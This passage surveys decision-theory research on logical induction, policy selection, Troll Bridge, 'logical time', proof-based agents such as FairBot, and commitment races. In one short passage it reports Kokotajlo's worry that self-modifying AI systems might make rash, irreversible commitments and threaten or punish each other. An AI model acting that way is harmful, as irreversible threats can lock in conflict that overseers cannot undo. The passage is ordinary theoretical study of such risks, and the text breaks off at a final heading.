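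The deductive process can give an agent too much information before it chooses a policy. Demski imagines an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers, a task that is burdensome but better for the agent than never existing. The agent should choose to plant flowers as long as it does not yet know whether it exists. If the deductive process starts with axioms about the agent, or with its sensory data, the agent can infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, and it may then see no reason to plant them.

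### How early to choose

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The table compares three rules for a decision on day 1,048,576. It assumes that the digit is even and that, if the agent doesn't yet know the digit when it chooses its policy, its beliefs are sensible enough for it to see the value of paying.

| f(n) | Policy chosen on | Digit settled on day 500 | Digit settled on day 15 | Days on which the agent relies on beliefs from the first 100 days |
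|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | day 524,288 | refuses | refuses | up to day 200 |
| log n | day 20 | pays | refuses | up to about day 10^30 |
| log log n | day 4 | pays | pays | up to a day whose number has over 10^29 digits |

If f(n) is too large, the agent has already learned the digit or the predictor's forecast when it chooses its policy, and it makes the same mistakes as an agent without policy selection. If f(n) is too small, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs that may be nonsense. The last column matters because an inductor's early prices can be arbitrary. With f(n) = log n, a hundred days of bad prices can lead to bad decisions for about 10^30 days.

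Demski regards this as a real trade-off. To accept muggings on easier digits, an agent has to take more far-fetched possibilities seriously. In 2019 Demski added that early beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent could choose a cautious policy such as waiting. Demski also said that logical induction gives almost no guarantee of this.

Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding immediately how to respond, but Demski answered that the agent's earliest beliefs are too poor for it to recognise one. Richard Ngo proposed using a still earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n), but this moves the problem to the earlier day. Martín Soto later argued that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also base the decision on sillier beliefs, and that no general solution exists.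 The beliefs must be late enough to include the information the agent should use and early enough to exclude the information it should ignore. To know which information is which, the agent must either have thought about it already or have started with the right prior by luck.

Diffractor's post contains an example that supports Soto. An agent faces a mugging on a random bit that pays $2 on 1 if the agent would pay $1 on 0. Beforehand, it may look at a second bit, which matches the first with 75% probability. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. Suppose the agent looks and pays only if the second bit is 1. If Omega holds the second bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done, this policy is worth

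0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625,

so looking helps. But if Omega also sets the second bit to 0 in the imagined case, the agent never receives the $2 and still sometimes pays, for an average loss of 12.5 cents. The second bit becomes available at the same time in both versions. Whether the agent should use it depends on what Omega varies, which no rule based on the day alone can determine. A policy chosen before looking could allow for both versions, but only if the early beliefs already include how Omega treats the bit.

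### Troll Bridge

For one problem, no choice of f seems to help as long as f(n) keeps growing. *Troll Bridge*, in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, gives a story for the kind of example Eisenstat used in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. An agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay put for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". For an agent that explores, this means crossing because its exploration rule requires it. An agent that crosses because it expects to benefit is safe.

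Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, its utility is −10". Demski sketches an argument, again due mainly to Eisenstat, that goes roughly as follows for large n.

1. Suppose that the deductive process has produced a proof of X by day f(n).
2. The agent's estimate for crossing on day f(n) is then close to −10, which is less than the 0 it expects from staying.
3. The agent therefore crosses only if it is exploring.
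4. If it is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10, so X is true.

This shows that if X has a proof, X is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem they prove X. Once the agent finds that proof, it crosses only when it explores, and then the explosion seems to confirm its belief. An agent that uses each day's prices directly might cross safely for years before this happens. Policy selection only postpones it. If the proof becomes available on day 1,000 and f(n) = log n, the agent can keep crossing until about day 10^301.

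The agent would give up the 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is sure that crossing would lead to the explosion. One reader defended an agent that acts only on proofs, arguing that to cross, it would have to prove that crossing is safe, which would require proving its own consistency, and it cannot do that. Demski grants that such an agent has some excuse for staying, since it can never know that its logic is consistent, but an agent with probabilities should be able to judge that crossing is probably safe. Demski compares the reasoning behind staying to that of a chess player who rejects a winning queen sacrifice on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice their queen, and a bad player would go on to spoil the win.

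Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works for logical inductors, and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial money trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that such a trader would immediately lose its money if the inductor became certain of each sentence on the day it was proved, but agreed that the argument needed more careful checking.

Step 2 is the argument's weak point. When a proof of X appears, buying shares in X becomes a sure profit, and some trader in an ordinary inductor can bet enough on X to outweigh all the others. Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) changes the traders' budgets to limit how much each can bet. A proof of X then no longer guarantees that the agent will believe X, so the argument fails and the agent can keep crossing. However, the agent may also disregard a valid proof. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021),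 Demski accepts that looser logical reasoning can block the argument, but calls this fortuitous.

### Testing promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set aside the question of what a rejected action would have led to. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. For each decision, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees only that option's reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward.

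First, the agent must not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate may not exceed its average reward.

Second, the agent needs a reason to reject a hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

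This removes the first obstacle. Suppose an agent always takes the 5, for a reward of 0.5, while a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises 1. The hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields exactly the promised reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the 10 almost always. In Garrabrant's market, the trader who bet on a low reward for the 10 was never tested this way.

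An auction provides an algorithm for this. Each hypothesis bids its promise, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose one hypothesis has $1.90, recommends the 5 and promises 0.9, while another has $1, recommends the 10 and promises 0.8. The first wins three times, losing 40 cents each time, which leaves it with 70 cents. The second then outbids it and gains 20 cents per round. Small allowances give every hypothesis new chances later, and the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero. The procedure takes only slightly more time than its slowest permitted hypotheses.

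The agents also learn to bet sensibly on late digits. In one example, they choose on round t between a sure amount and the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of π. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, the agents learn to take the digit when the sure amount is below one half and the sure amount when it is above. In Newcomb's problem they learn to take one box, because a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts the million turns out to be right. The proof requires the predictor to be right on test rounds too. In Garrabrant's variant, where the market cannot predict exploration, testing the 5 may pay 0.005 instead of 0.105.

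Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor but rejected this approach because of the first obstacle. Randomising would help, but they do not think rationality should require it. They suspect one could build their kind of agent from an inductor that explores.

Their theory does not address the second obstacle, because it aims at the highest reward in the current round. When the agent knows that the hidden bit is 0, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 0.010 will pass every test. The larger reward for taking the 5 comes only in rounds where the bit is 1, so tests in rounds where the bit is 0 cannot reveal that reward.

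## Logical time gets its name, 2018

Policy selection works in Newcomb's problem only if the agent chooses its policy on an earlier day than the predictor makes its forecast. This assumes that the agent and the predictor can be placed in a single order. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant described such an order as having a past and a future, and Abram Demski wrote about it under the name "logical time".

### Past, future and everything else

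Garrabrant pictures the world as a network of computations, including you, like the causal diagrams that statisticians draw. An arrow runs from one computation to another if the second depends directly on the first. Anything with a path of arrows leading to you is in your past, and anything you can reach by following the arrows is in your future. Everything else is "space-like separated" from you, a phrase from relativity for events so far apart that no signal can pass between them.

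Roughly, you observe your past and control your future, but this order is not that of physical time. An event from last year that had no effect on what algorithm you are running or what you have observed counts as space-like separated from you. Someone working out the whole network could calculate it before or after you and get the same results. You may also control things you would prefer not to. One of Garrabrant's examples is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which your own probability makes true or false.

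Garrabrant used this picture to argue that the standard case for Bayesian probability has a gap. According to that case, anyone who violates the laws of probability could switch to probabilities that would be more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose you assign 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, and your score is the sum of your squared errors. Your total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Assigning 50% to each would lower it to 0.50 in both cases.

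The comparison holds the weather fixed while your probabilities change. It breaks down for the sentence about your own probability, here called χ:

| Probability of χ | Probability of "not χ" | Is χ true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | yes | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | no | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | no | 0.72 |
| 50% | 100% | no | 0.25 |

If the two probabilities add up to 100%, the error is at least 0.50. The last row violates the laws of probability and has half that error. Garrabrant concludes that the usual reasons for being Bayesian cover only facts that your beliefs don't affect. That may be why logical inductors, which have to assign probabilities to sentences like χ, don't seem entirely Bayesian.

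### Objections to the picture

Garrabrant had said that we know the things in our past and so need no probabilities for them. A reader objected that we would then have no need for detectives or historians. The reader also described a coin that has been tossed and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed, but we still need a probability for heads. Garrabrant's definition can handle this case, because the covered coin has not yet affected us and is therefore space-like separated from us.

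Garrabrant conceded that a coin with a random bias is a harder case. Suppose the coin is tossed many times and you see some of the results. The bias influenced what you saw, so it is in your past, but after seeing seven heads in ten tosses you still don't know what it is. Something can therefore be in your past without your knowing it, so the network cannot serve as a record of what you have learned.

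The first reader also pointed to Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from requirements on how degrees of plausibility should extend ordinary logic. The theorem involves neither time nor the effects of believing something, so Garrabrant's criticism doesn't apply to at least one standard argument. But Cox's theorem only restricts how probabilities fit together. The first three rows of the table all satisfy it, so it gives no grounds for choosing between them.

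Another suggestion was to stay Bayesian and include a model of the believer, so that an agent could work out what each possible belief in χ would lead to. The agent would still have to choose one of those beliefs, and if it chose for accuracy alone, it would return to the case in the last row. The reader's remaining objection was that our beliefs don't affect most of the future, such as the date on which the Sun engulfs the Earth. Garrabrant can accept this, since in the network such events are not in our future.

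### Demski's version

Abram Demski writes in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) that the name "logical time" came up in a conference call. He calls logical time an informal concept, asks readers not to take it too seriously, and has no interest in a formal definition except as part of a theory of logical causality, meaning a theory of what would be different if some logical fact were different. Logical time adds nothing formal to such a theory. When a reader proposed "functional time" instead, Demski preferred "logical" because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless but proofs come in an order.

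In Demski's first example, you are playing chess and consider moving your bishop. You play out the rest of the game in your head, lose after several moves, and decide against the move. Nobody plays that losing game on a board, but the game you do play depends on how it ended, so you are logically later than the imagined game.

The second example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if you seem likely to pay on arrival, when paying will no longer gain you anything. Demski's driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions and judges you from his experience with other people. His judgement can be accurate because a much earlier logical fact governs how faces relate to behaviour. Both his forecast and your payment depend on that fact. The example leaves open whether deciding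 to pay controls the earlier fact or only reveals it, and the case for paying depends on the answer.

Demski then argues that every game is in a sense a repeated game. To forecast the outcome, an agent looks at similar problems that are small enough to work through, including the same game between players with less time to think. The agent is then later in logical time than those smaller games, so it can respond to them as if they were previous rounds.

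Suppose two players each think for 16 seconds before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. Each can work out what the other would do after eight seconds, the eight-second players can do the same for four seconds, and so on. If the one-second players cooperate and everyone else copies the move their opponent would make with half as much time, all of them cooperate and get $2. This is tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games, but here the players play only once.

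The analogy makes cooperation possible but not likely. By the folk theorem of game theory, almost any outcome can be stable in repeated play, even one where both players nearly always defect. A player who cares only about the present level gains $1 by defecting there. If both players reason like this at every level, they get $1 instead of $2. Demski doesn't think repeating the whole series would help, because a series of repeated games is only a longer repeated game.

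### Ordering facts by when their proofs appear

Demski's most definite model is a machine that proves every theorem in some order, such as from shortest proof to longest. The logical time of a fact is then the moment the machine proves it.

This order cannot also be an order of influence. As with Presburger arithmetic, choosing different axioms or adding a lemma can reverse it, even if the theorems stay the same. If proof order determined influence, a mathematician could change which facts depend on which by writing down a lemma. Eisenstat's counterexample also showed that there can be a very short proof that an untaken action implies a consequence, even though taking the action would not have led to it.

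In the chess example, the imagined game is "earlier" than your move in three senses. You learn its result before you move, you use the result in choosing your move, and a different result could have changed your move. The example causes no trouble because all three hold together, but in other cases some hold without the others.

Nate Soares's *notes on can you control the past*, addressed to Joe Carlsmith, describes a case in which you check on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331 and bet accordingly. Later, Soares uses a different calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which involves checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that this longer calculation caused your bet, although it contains the calculation you relied on.

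Suppose the second calculation tries the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 in turn and stops at the first one that divides 1331. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so it goes on to 11, finds that 1331 = 11 × 11 × 11, and reports "not prime". It uses the result for 7 to decide whether to continue, but if someone tampered with that step so that 7 seemed to divide 1331, it would stop sooner and still report "not prime".

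| First item | Second item | Is the first learned before the second? | Is it used in computing the second? | Can it influence the second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 7 divides 1331 | Your bet | yes | yes | yes |
| Your bet | The report "not prime" | yes | no | no |
| Whether 7 divides 1331 | The report "not prime" | yes | yes | no |
| What your decision rule recommends in Newcomb's problem | The predictor's forecast | not by you | yes | yes |

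In Garrabrant's network, your bet and the primality test are space-like separated. Both depend on arithmetic, but neither depends on the other, even though one happens first in physical time.

The last row follows Soares's account of Newcomb's problem. A predictor may be unable to foresee what you would draw if asked for a picture, yet easily work out whether you would take one box, because it only has to work out the simple rule by which you decide. Soares holds that this rule controls what happens after each place where somebody runs it or works it out, including how the boxes are filled, but that the full person, with all the details the predictor ignored, does not control the past. Carlsmith found this coherent but could also imagine saying that the person controls both, and suspected the remaining disagreement was about the best way to talk.

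The last thing an agent learns can thus be the first in the order of influence. Neither the order in which an agent learns things nor the list of steps in a computation is enough to show what can influence what. We can test for influence in a calculator by changing one step and seeing whether the output changes, but there is no agreed way to do this for an agent's reasoning.

### Can logical induction merge the two clocks?

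In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can search longer proofs and the predictor has stronger axioms, so each is later than the other by one measure. Demski argues that logical induction reduces the two measures to one, since an inductor eventually learns to predict what a stronger theory would predict. More days of computing then have roughly the same effect as more axioms.

Demski gives this argument in two sentences, but known theorems about inductors support a large part of it. Suppose that, for each program in a list of programs that all finish, ZFC has a short proof of what the program prints, while Peano arithmetic can prove it only by tracing the whole run. If ZFC is consistent, its proofs give the correct outputs, so Peano arithmetic proves the same statements, but with much longer proofs. As long as a program can list the statements efficiently, provability induction applies,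 so an inductor that uses only Peano arithmetic comes to assign them probabilities near 1 without waiting for those proofs. An agent's choice in a decision problem is the output of a program that finishes, so this covers the cases that matter most for predictors.

Logical time doesn't cover everything that ZFC proves. For example, ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes confident that ZFC has a proof of this, but it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For questions that no finite computation settles, the strength of a theory remains a separate dimension from time.

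Even where the two merge, nobody can say how many days a given axiom is equivalent to, because the guarantees for inductors concern infinite sequences and allow any finite number of exceptions.

### When each agent predicts the other

To predict something, an agent has to be logically later than it. Demski describes two agents that try to predict each other as competing to be later, although in some games, such as chicken, an agent would in a sense rather be earlier. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, each player in effect comes after the other. Demski leaves open whether this is a flaw in game theory or whether logical time can really run in a loop.

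A single clock does not rule out such loops. Suppose an agent thinks about the nth Newcomb problem until day 2^n and always takes one box. For each n, "the agent takes one box in problem n" is then a theorem that a program can easily write down. By provability induction, a predictor that runs its own inductor only until day n will give this theorem a price near 1 once n is large. The agent runs for much longer and can recompute the predictor's day-n price exactly, so each can predict the other's output.

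In this example, the accuracy of the forecasts follows from a theorem, but the agent is only assumed to settle into a regular pattern. If the agent's choices looked random to every efficient trader, the predictor would learn only how often the agent takes one box.

Demski also cites a result that agents built on inductors converge, "more or less", to correlated equilibria when they play against each other. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves may be linked, as if they were all watching the same traffic light, but no player who knows their own move would gain by changing it. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* proves convergence for a repeated game between inductors of similar strength, by adapting a 1997 proof about players who learn from each other's past moves.

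However, the proof assumes that in the limit, a player's own move gives no evidence about what the others will do. This excludes exactly the cases where players predict each other's individual moves. A reader asked whether the assumption holds in any non-trivial case, for instance when the players are perfectly symmetric. Two copies of one program with the same input seem to violate it, because their moves always match.

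Without the assumption, the result can fail. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, with invented payoffs that give the first player $1 if the coins differ, one cent if both show heads and nothing if both show tails. The opponent wants the coins to match. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose almost evenly at random, and the first player earns about 50 cents per round. But suppose the opponent is a far stronger inductor that can work out the first player's choice in advance, except when the first player explores. The first player can then hardly ever produce a mismatch, so it does best by always showing heads and collecting one cent per round.

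*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* also sketches, without proof, how two equally strong inductors might coordinate in chicken, a game where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One player starts with a rich trader that bets against swerving on even days, and the other with a similar trader for odd days. Each player learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight, because going straight on those days leads to a crash. The players probably keep doing this after the traders run out of money. Who swerves depends on the date and on which traders happened to start rich, and neither player is logically later than the other.

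### Does a fallible forecast break the loop?

Demski suggests that these loops never fully close, because an early predictor that does anything other than run the agent's computation has some chance of being wrong. The agent's choice therefore always adds a little information, so the agent comes later than the predictor. If a predictor is 99% sure of one-boxing, and such forecasts are right 99% of the time, learning the choice adds about 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin. Relying on stronger axioms carries a similar risk, because adding axioms to a consistent theory can make it inconsistent.

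This intuition is too strong as a general claim. In the earlier example, an agent counts to a very large number for a year and then takes one box on its last line. A predictor can prove that the counting ends and read the last line, without running the program or using any axiom that the agent lacks. That forecast is as reliable as any other proof from the same axioms. The claim is more plausible for inductors, since no theorem guarantees that any particular early price is accurate.

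A small chance that the forecast is wrong means we know slightly more after the agent acts than before, but this also affects only the order in which we learn things. The forecast still depends on how the agent reasons, and if the agent reacts to the forecast, its action depends on the forecast too.

Programs that read each other's code can form a closed loop with no guessing at all. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* lists four ways in which two decisions can be related. Neither player knows the other's decision, the first can respond to the second, the second can respond to the first, or each can try to respond to the other. If both programs attempt the last by simulating each other, they run forever, because every simulation contains another one. Programs that search for proofs can succeed. Here are three that play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves:

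| Program | Rule | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates, otherwise defect | both cooperate |
| RaifBot | defect if there is a proof that the other defects, otherwise cooperate | both defect |
| ContrarianBot | defect if there is a proof that the other cooperates, otherwise cooperate | both cooperate, but neither can prove it |

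The first two results follow from Löb's theorem. Let X be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If X has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so X is true. Peano arithmetic proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The same argument applied to "both RaifBots defect" shows that the RaifBots defect. If ContrarianBot could prove that its copy cooperates, both would defect and the proven statement would be false, so a sound theory contains no such proof.

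Each FairBot cooperates because it can prove that the other does. If "earlier" means that one decision can respond to another, each decision would have to come before the other, which no partial order allows. The loop alone doesn't determine whether the bots cooperate. FairBot and RaifBot each form the same loop with a copy of themselves, but whether they cooperate depends on which kind of proof they look for.

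### Agents with different logical clocks

In a comment on Demski's post, dranorter recounts the example that motivated the term. You are the hitchhiker, and Ekman has already noticed that you are lying about paying. Repeating the promise won't help, because you are the same person who had to lie a moment ago. You need to show that logical time has passed since then.

You could tell a story in which an earlier version of you got a ride and didn't pay, so Ekman learned from this and left a second version in the desert. You have to convince Ekman that you come after both events and have learned from them. You also have to show that you won't change your mind in the car, where you'll have plenty of time to think, which can move you further along in logical time.

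If you and Ekman had the same notion of logical time and both knew it, you might easily prove your position in it. You could do this the way people prove they remember a shared past, by mentioning a small detail or using an agreed signal. But two agents may be unable to imagine the same series of earlier games, or may have no incentive to. For instance, you might believe you are in the third round, in which hitchhikers have learned to pay. Ekman's imagined series might include a fourth, in which hitchhikers have learned to look as if they were in the third. Ekman would then drive off without you, even if you meant to pay.

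According to dranorter, one of the real questions is when, and to what extent, agents will have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. Even if two agents both measured logical time in inductor days, their notions could still be incompatible, because their inductors might settle the same fact on very different days.

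## Moving first in logical time, 2019 to 2026

An agent that is later in logical time can predict the others, but in games such as chicken this is the worse position, because an agent that adapts to others' decisions lets them choose first.

### Chicken and the cost of prediction

In chicken, each driver can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs in dollars are as follows, with yours listed first:

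| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| You go straight | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

The best reply is always the opposite of what the other driver does. Suppose one driver decides to go straight without considering the opponent, while the other predicts the opponent perfectly and picks the best reply. The predictor sees that going straight would cause a crash, so it swerves and gets $1, while the driver who went straight gets $3.

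More computing power doesn't help the predictor. In the discussion below *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a reader described a cautious agent that goes straight only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will swerve. Another reader thought a human shouldn't swerve against such an agent, even if it had vastly more computing power, because it would foresee the human's choice and swerve. The first reader agreed, if the human assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, the human can't rule out that the agent might "prove" the human will swerve, and go straight. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the player who trusts stronger axioms beats the player who can search through longer proofs.

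Deciding without looking pays only against an opponent who responds. Let p be your probability that the opponent will predict you and respond, and suppose that it has otherwise already decided to go straight. Going straight without looking is then worth

3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10.

If you predict and respond instead, you get $1 against an opponent who has already committed. Suppose you get $2 on average against another responder. Your expected payoff is then 1 + p dollars, and committing is better if p is above 11/12, or about 92%. If both drivers are 95% sure that the other will respond, each expects $2.35 from committing and $1.95 from responding, so both commit and crash.

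### The race to know least

An updateless agent in a game tries to choose its policy before it learns anything about the other players' strategies. Demski first described such an agent as wanting to move first in every game, then corrected this to wanting the option of moving first. Deciding earlier cannot hurt if one of the choices is to decide later. The agent has an advantage over opponents who predict its policy and respond to it. It can bully them or commit not to give in to bullies.

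When two updateless agents meet, each wants the other to adapt. Each would also like to predict the other's reaction before it commits, but must do so without learning anything that might weaken its own position. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

The task also gets harder as the time for it shrinks. Chicken has two possible actions, four rules for reacting to the opponent's action, 16 for reacting to which of those four rules the opponent uses, and 65,536 for reacting to which of those 16 it uses. An agent that wants to stay ahead has to choose from a longer list at each level, yet still decide quickly and simply enough for others to predict it.

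Policy selection, in which an agent chooses its policy using its beliefs from an early day, doesn't help here because both agents can choose early. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking. An agent can coordinate with its later self this way because both start from the same early beliefs. Two separate agents have no reason to start from the same beliefs, and neither can check the other's early beliefs without learning more.

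### FairBot as a repeated game

Demski thinks agents need something like experience to coordinate, and finds a simple form of it even in agents that use only logic. One such agent is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used provability logic to study a class of such programs, and showed that programs can cooperate without identical code and without ever cooperating with a defector.

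One can calculate what these programs do by imagining a series of rounds. Demski takes this method from Patrick LaVictoire's guide to Löb's theorem, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it has held in every earlier round. Round 1 has no earlier rounds, so everything counts as provable there. Eventually the moves stop changing, and the programs really make these final moves. A statement is really provable only if it holds in every round.

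The table applies this to FairBot and to ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Programs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and a program that always defects | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot and ContrarianBot | C, D | D, D | D, C | D, C |
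| ContrarianBot and ContrarianBot | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

Demski points out that FairBot plays grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Two FairBots therefore always cooperate with each other. ContrarianBot defects in the first two rounds, so FairBot keeps defecting against it even though ContrarianBot cooperates from round 3 on.

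The cautious driver in chicken follows ContrarianBot's rule, with swerving in place of cooperating. The last row therefore shows that two such drivers both swerve. Against someone who always goes straight, the cautious driver goes straight in round 1 and swerves in every later round. So it ends up with $1, and the other driver gets $3.

Round 1 of this calculation represents the case in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and so proves everything, and later rounds represent cases in which more of its consistency statements hold. The rounds don't measure how long anyone has to search for a proof. Unlike a grim-trigger player, which responds to actual moves, FairBot responds to a "history" of logical possibilities that will never occur.

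*Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) extends the idea to separate games. Agents that can read each other's code can base their actions in one game on how they behave in another. This can put the games in a sequence or a loop, whatever their order in physical time.

### What limits on proof length change

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Suppose that FairBot looks only at proofs of up to k symbols. One might expect two copies to defect, since each seems to need a short proof about the other's very long search. But Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let X(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose one can prove that, for every k,

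if X(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then X(k) is true.

If f grows fast enough, X(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, X(k) is roughly the statement that two copies with the limit k both cooperate, so they cooperate if k is large enough.

Nobody knows how large the limit must be for two FairBots to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists two open problems about this. One is how much longer the proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than the proof of its hypothesis. The other is to find an explicit limit above which two FairBots cooperate, using a repaired version of the original argument. The paper suggests starting by running the search in a weak formal system and recording the smallest limit at which cooperation appears. Until someone finds such a limit, a programmer can't tell from the theorem whether a thousand symbols would be enough or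 a trillion would be needed.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) named the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. It concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how they came to face those options. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. They therefore want to commit as soon as possible. They also have reasons to wait and learn more, but the pressure to be first leads them to commit earlier than would be best for the group.

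Kokotajlo mainly worries that AI systems able to change their own code might make rash commitments they cannot take back. For example, two of them might each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same share of the most each could get.

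Suppose Alice and Bob share the proceeds of a project. Bob can have $100 as long as Alice takes no more than $50, and every further dollar for Alice costs Bob $2. The Nash solution gives Alice $50 and Bob $100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about $66.67. Suppose also that Bob has committed to punish anyone who denies him his Nash share, and Alice has committed to punish anyone who denies her the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. They will fight, even though each only meant to resist unfair demands.

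Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a serious problem. One reader objected that commitments are useless if the other side doesn't observe them. In a game of chicken, for example, if one driver puts on a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like committing to act on prior beliefs. If both drivers wear blindfolds because they expect the other to look, they can still crash.

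### Soto's case that updatelessness is not enough

In February 2024 Martín Soto argued against the view, held by some people, that very intelligent agents would avoid these races by being updateless. Learning a fact helps an agent when the fact is useful, but others may exploit an agent whose actions depend on that fact. In the game of chicken, an agent that responds to its opponent's move avoids a crash but gives the opponent power over what it does. Even thinking about the opponent's incentives can give the opponent this power, since it is a crude way of predicting the opponent.

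Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on all the facts, others can still exploit that dependence. Otherwise, the agent has been updateless from the start.

An agent that knew every future situation could avoid the trade-off. It could compute a digit of π when a quiz-show host asks for it and then forget it, so that it would still pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging. But agents rarely know which situations they will face, or what a fact will lead them to discover, so they have to decide what to ignore using their current beliefs. Soto therefore thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

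Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. They react to each new fact as their past selves would have wanted, so learning it should not harm them unless somebody punishes them for having learned it. Soto agreed, and explained that describing agents as "scared" to learn had been a caricature. Agents still have to choose which facts should affect which actions. Those with different early beliefs will choose differently, and they may crash as a result.

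Another reader preferred an agent that updates on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit it can compute, but the reader thought such cases were rare enough that the loss was acceptable. Soto answered that other agents might still try to profit from committing before they compute, and that nobody has drawn a sharp line between computations and observations.

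### Making it costly to commit first

Several replies try to remove the incentive to commit first. In a discussion below Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose you consider $5 each fair and someone demands $6. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns them slightly less than $5 on average. Committing to it earlier would not have helped them. Under this policy you average about $3.33, compared with the $4 you would get by always accepting.

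A reader of Soto's post applied the same idea to programs that play chicken and can read each other's code. The programs first try to agree on a fair plan, such as letting a coin toss decide who swerves. With the payoffs above, this is worth $2 to each. If your program finds that the opponent has committed to going straight, it still goes straight with some probability q. The opponent then gets

3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q,

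which is below $2 if q is above 1/13. With q = 8%, the opponent averages $1.96 and you average 12 cents. You lose 88 cents compared with always swerving, but anyone who foresees this policy does better by joining the plan. The design rewards opponents for making their cooperation easy to verify, so they should want to think about you before they commit.

Soto objected that agreeing on a plan requires thinking about the opponent, which an agent in a commitment race may have decided not to do. Soto also objected that the programs need compatible ideas of fairness, and an opponent could respond to your policy by punishing every idea of fairness that differs from its own. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents not to reward such attempts to outdo each other. Soto asks why most of them should share this attitude when it depends on their early beliefs.

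Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory. Dai suggested that the best anyone can do might be to race as cleverly as possible. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only described what a solution should look like.

The arithmetic shows that these designs discourage opponents who choose by consequences and can foresee the response. They don't help against an opponent who committed without considering the response, because you pay the 88 cents without changing what the opponent does.

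### Is there a deadline?

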